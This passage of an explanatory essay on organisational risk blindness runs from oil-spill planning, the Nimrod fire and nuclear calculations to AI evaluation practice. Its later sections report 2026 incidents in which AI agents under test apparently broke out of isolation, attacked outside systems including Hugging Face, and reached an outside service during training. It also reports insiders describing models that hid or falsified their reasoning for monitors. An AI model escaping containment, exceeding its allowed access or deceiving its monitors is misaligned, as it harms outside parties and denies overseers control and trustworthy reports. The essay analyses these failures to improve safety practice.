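The plan assumed less wind for the 200,000-barrel spill than for one of 4,000 barrels. Clarke, a sociologist, concludes that the organisations involved used a "disqualification heuristic", a habit of filtering out information that contradicts a belief in safety and giving weight to information that supports it. They remembered 12 years without a catastrophic spill from the pipeline and gave less weight to the hundreds of ships lost around the world each year. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the accident, he said it was "impossible" because "we have the perfect system".

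Clarke doesn't think greed is a sufficient explanation. Alyeska had a motive to keep costs down, but Alaska's environmental regulator approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had reduced its ability to monitor ships in the area. Each organisation could be reassured by the others' approval. When three organisations rely on the same company's estimate, their agreement is little better evidence than the estimate itself.

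He also distinguishes the risk of one voyage from that of the whole business. Suppose each voyage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a major spill. Anyone planning a single voyage can reasonably call a spill very unlikely, but over 7,000 voyages there is about a 50% chance of at least one spill.

### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

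The inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and says that writing the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the safety case documented the aircraft's supposed safety instead of analysing it, so serious design flaws lay dormant for decades.

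Thirty years without a fatal fire were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a hidden flaw gave the fleet a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year, it would have had a 55% chance of flying for 30 years without one. Conditions had also changed. *Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech by the inquiry's author published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, says that the aircraft were getting older, the RAF was using them heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the defence ministry was cutting its budget. An earlier report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. According to a chapter of the inquiry, *XV230 Chapter 13*, managers did not take enough notice of this warning, and nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks.

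The inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, recommended renaming such documents "Risk Cases". *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists other weaknesses, including excessive length, obscure language, outsourcing, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. A new name would not by itself stop a writer from assuming the conclusion. A better safeguard is to ask, before the work starts, which finding would show that the system is unsafe. None of the three AI test reports that Reed and colleagues examined named such a finding. Their conclusions may still have been right, but readers could not tell whether the developers had tested them or assumed them.

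### Two calculations about bombs

Physicists building the first atomic bombs considered whether an explosion could start nuclear fusion in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. In August 1946, after the United States had already exploded several bombs, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report explaining why they did not expect this. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog Nuclear Secrecy that the physicists' reasoning before the first test in 1945 was probably similar, but he is not sure.

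Fusion could spread only if newly heated air produced energy faster than it lost it. The report examined the most dangerous reaction, between two nitrogen nuclei. Where measurements were missing, it used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that every collision between sufficiently fast nuclei causes a reaction. Energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the temperature where the margin was narrowest, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in such a large fireball a further cooling effect would stop the reaction.

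The report nevertheless ended by noting a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because the experimental basis was poor. The physicist Percy Bridgman had raised a related fear that year about a planned underwater test, writing that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory. In 1979 two scientists found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. A reaction in the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start it.

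Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, released 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuels the explosion, and assumed that the more common lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7, which also produced tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

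The Bravo forecast was wrong because of an assumption that the designers had not thought worth testing, so even perfect arithmetic would not have corrected it. An error of the same size, 2.5-fold, would also have exceeded the narrowest margin in the atmosphere report. But the report calculated that margin using assumptions chosen to overstate the danger, and it had separate reasons to think that no bomb could create the necessary conditions. The Bravo designers had made a best estimate, and they had no second argument for an upper limit on the yield if that estimate was wrong.

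The atmosphere report also had an easier question to answer, because it only had to show that losses exceeded gains, whereas the Bravo designers had to predict a particular number. An AI evaluator can sometimes choose an easier question too. They could assume that a model succeeds at every step of a cyberattack that nobody has been able to test, and ask whether the attack would still fail. This is easier than predicting how well the model would do. If the attack would still fail, ruling it out depends on fewer untested assumptions. The most capable models may no longer pass such a demanding test, in which case the developer has to rely on safeguards.

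### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In all these cases, people had at least considered the danger. An organisation can also leave one out when it decides which dangers to look for. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has tracked a capability only if the harm it could cause meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to the harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
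- The harm is severe, such as thousands of deaths.
- The harm is new, in that people could not already have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion as one of four tracked categories. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It could exclude persuasion because the resulting harm did not meet the framework's conditions for a tracked category, so it did not have to claim that its models were bad at persuading people.

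*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI had beaten debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. These results weaken two possible reasons for leaving persuasion out, namely that the ability is speculative and that it is impossible to measure.

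The experiments provide much less evidence about severity. Suppose a conversation with a canvasser changes one vote in 100 and a conversation with an AI system changes three. A campaign that holds 10,000 conversations gains 200 more votes by using AI, while one that holds ten million gains 200,000 more. The harm depends heavily on how many people would talk to the system and whether opponents use one too, which an experiment with recruited participants can't establish. The fifth condition is also an obstacle to bringing persuasion back, because political manipulation usually works gradually and people can often respond before the damage is complete.

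That condition is reasonable for a framework about sudden catastrophes, but it excludes harms that build up slowly, however large they become. OpenAI's later document for European and Californian regulators does cover harmful manipulation.

Persuasion could also be one step in a cyberattack, a scenario that OpenAI does track. An attacker may find it easier to talk an employee into handing over a password than to break the software. A model that persuades better than an expert could therefore make an attack more likely to succeed without finding any new flaws in the software. The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues are a good reason for OpenAI to include persuasion in its cyber tests, though they do not show that it was wrong to drop the persuasion category.

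### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each discovered that they had wrongly assumed the models they were testing could not reach outside systems. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, summarises their disclosures. In July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had compromised the systems of three organisations in similar cybersecurity tests. Meta reported a similar case in August.

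Capability tests depend heavily on the assumption that the test environment is closed. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators may remove its safeguards and tell it to attack. They consider this acceptable because a successful attack inside a closed environment harms nobody. If the environment is not closed, the test exposes outsiders to a model that has no safeguards and has been told to attack.

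METR's August report on the Hugging Face case shows that OpenAI had also taken for granted that its agents would work in isolation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Any risk estimate that treated them as separate would have been wrong. Even without communication, the risk grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its test, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. Communication makes this calculation unreliable, because one agent's discovery can help all the others.

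Another assumption was that the company would quickly notice such an incident. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's incidents began in April, more than three months before the company disclosed them, according to Anadolu Agency. A developer that in May had cited a lack of known incidents as evidence of safety would have been relying on incomplete records.

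METR also found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. A threat scenario that starts with a criminal's instructions or a power-seeking model would not have covered this case, because the agents caused harm while pursuing something close to the task OpenAI had given them.

These incidents resemble the Nimrod and Alyeska cases more closely than *Challenger*. The disclosures show that companies had not sufficiently checked a condition on which their tests relied, but not that staff saw agents leave earlier tests, analysed the events and declared them acceptable. Developers would be normalising such escapes if they went on to treat them as a routine part of testing. In September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions during a training run and reached an outside service, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work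 with its most capable models rather than accept the risk as routine.

### Pressure, professional culture and secrecy

Commercial pressure is the most obvious reason for a company to dismiss a danger, but the earlier cases suggest that it rarely leads people to gamble deliberately. At NASA it made compromise seem normal, and in the Nimrod case it left fewer people and less money to look for problems. At an AI company, the same pressure might shorten testing, or get staff into the habit of asking whether a model is more dangerous than the last one instead of whether it is safe, without anyone believing they were putting profit first.

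Professional culture can also lead organisations to treat a scenario as implausible. Vaughan attributes the agreement between NASA's managers and engineers partly to their shared training, which had taught them to expect limited budgets and imperfect designs. Many AI researchers have likewise spent years working with systems they can't fully explain, so a puzzling result may alarm them less than it would an outsider. No study comparable to Vaughan's, which drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, has tested this inside an AI company.

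Secrecy makes the other two harder to correct. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they visited infrequently and saw a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classified it as serious. AI evaluators can face the same limit if the developer decides which models and documents they see. METR had far better access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company's redactions meant the public had to rely on METR's judgement.

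### Staff who doubt the models are safe to release

In late November 2026, news reports said that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their newest internal models. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) cites researchers who described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布* (roughly, "models too powerful to release"), writes that the original report drew on more than 20 insiders, and that some feared leaders might put profit above safety. An AI commentator quoted in Liu's article said many insiders he knew had gone from uniform optimism to silence since June.

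OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The July break-in supports the spokesperson's first point, because it happened during an internal test.

Liu also reports that members of the public often reply that such warnings are a form of boasting. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers how powerful the model is. This is a good reason to give little weight to warnings that require no sacrifice from the company. Boasting is a weaker explanation for anonymous employees' criticism of their own executives, or for Anthropic's decision to delay training a model. A warning can also be true even if it is good marketing.

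The reports have a different weakness, which is that employees who speak to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues. The two companies employ thousands of people, and twenty worried insiders could share the view of most of the relevant researchers or of a small minority. The silence of other employees doesn't settle this, because they may stay quiet out of fear, loyalty or a lack of concern.

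A developer could make better use of internal doubts by asking its researchers and executives, separately and anonymously, how likely a model is to cause a particular harm within a year of release. If the researchers' typical answer is 1% and the executives' is 0.001%, the company has found a disagreement as large as NASA's over the shuttle, and found it before an accident instead of after one. The researchers might still be wrong, but the executives could no longer present their own figure as the company's settled view.

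### When a danger seems too likely

The same social processes can make people overestimate a danger. *Availability Cascades* describes how beliefs about risk can spread because people rely on one another's opinions. When people hear about a scenario often, they find it easier to picture, so it seems more probable and they talk about it more. If ten people warn of a danger but nine formed their opinion by listening to the first, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion.

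In 2019 OpenAI raised an alarm that later seemed excessive. That February it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and may have given others time to prepare, but critics can reasonably cite the episode when they hear similar warnings today.

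A shared culture can also make an outcome seem inevitable. Liu reports that Meta's chief AI officer criticised the industry for assuming that superintelligence must arrive and that the only question is how to make it safe. Someone who takes its arrival for granted may neglect the safer option of not building it, much as Alyeska neglected the threat of bad weather.

Case studies can't show whether organisations more often dismiss real dangers or take unfounded ones seriously, because researchers usually choose cases that ended in disaster. *Organizational disasters*, for example, draws its lessons about blind spots and the denial of risk from six failures, including the collapse of Barings Bank and the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. Suppose that 90% of organisations that suffer a disaster had dismissed warnings, but that 60% of the other organisations had too. If 1% of all organisations suffer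 a disaster, one that has dismissed warnings still has only about a 1.5% chance of suffering one. Nobody knows the true percentages, because few researchers investigate organisations where nothing went wrong. The calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere is a rare example of a scenario that was correctly ruled out and is still studied.

Investigators also read old documents knowing the outcome. The *Challenger* commission reported that a NASA technician had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. But Vaughan found the memo, which said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and listed ways to fix it. The technician later joined the team that made some of those changes. A warning that looks unmistakable afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. For example, more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official danger category as the boosters.

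Relying on experience is often sensible. *Fast and frugal crisis management* (MacGillivray, 2013) examines how people made decisions when drinking water became contaminated. They used simple rules, such as judging a warning by the credibility of its source or looking for a precedent. A water company gets many alarms and learns how most of them turn out, so it can use that experience to correct its rules. Developers of advanced AI get few chances to learn in this way, and each new model may differ from the earlier ones on which they base their expectations.

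Experiments avoid some of the problems of studying disasters afterwards, because researchers can compare people who received different information. Tinsley (2012) studied near misses in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People who learned that an earlier danger had passed without harm tended to take fewer precautions. This effect weakened or reversed when the description made clear how close the harm had come. An AI company that tells its staff "we contained the agent within days" may therefore make them less careful. They may become more careful if the company explains what the agent could have reached in that time.
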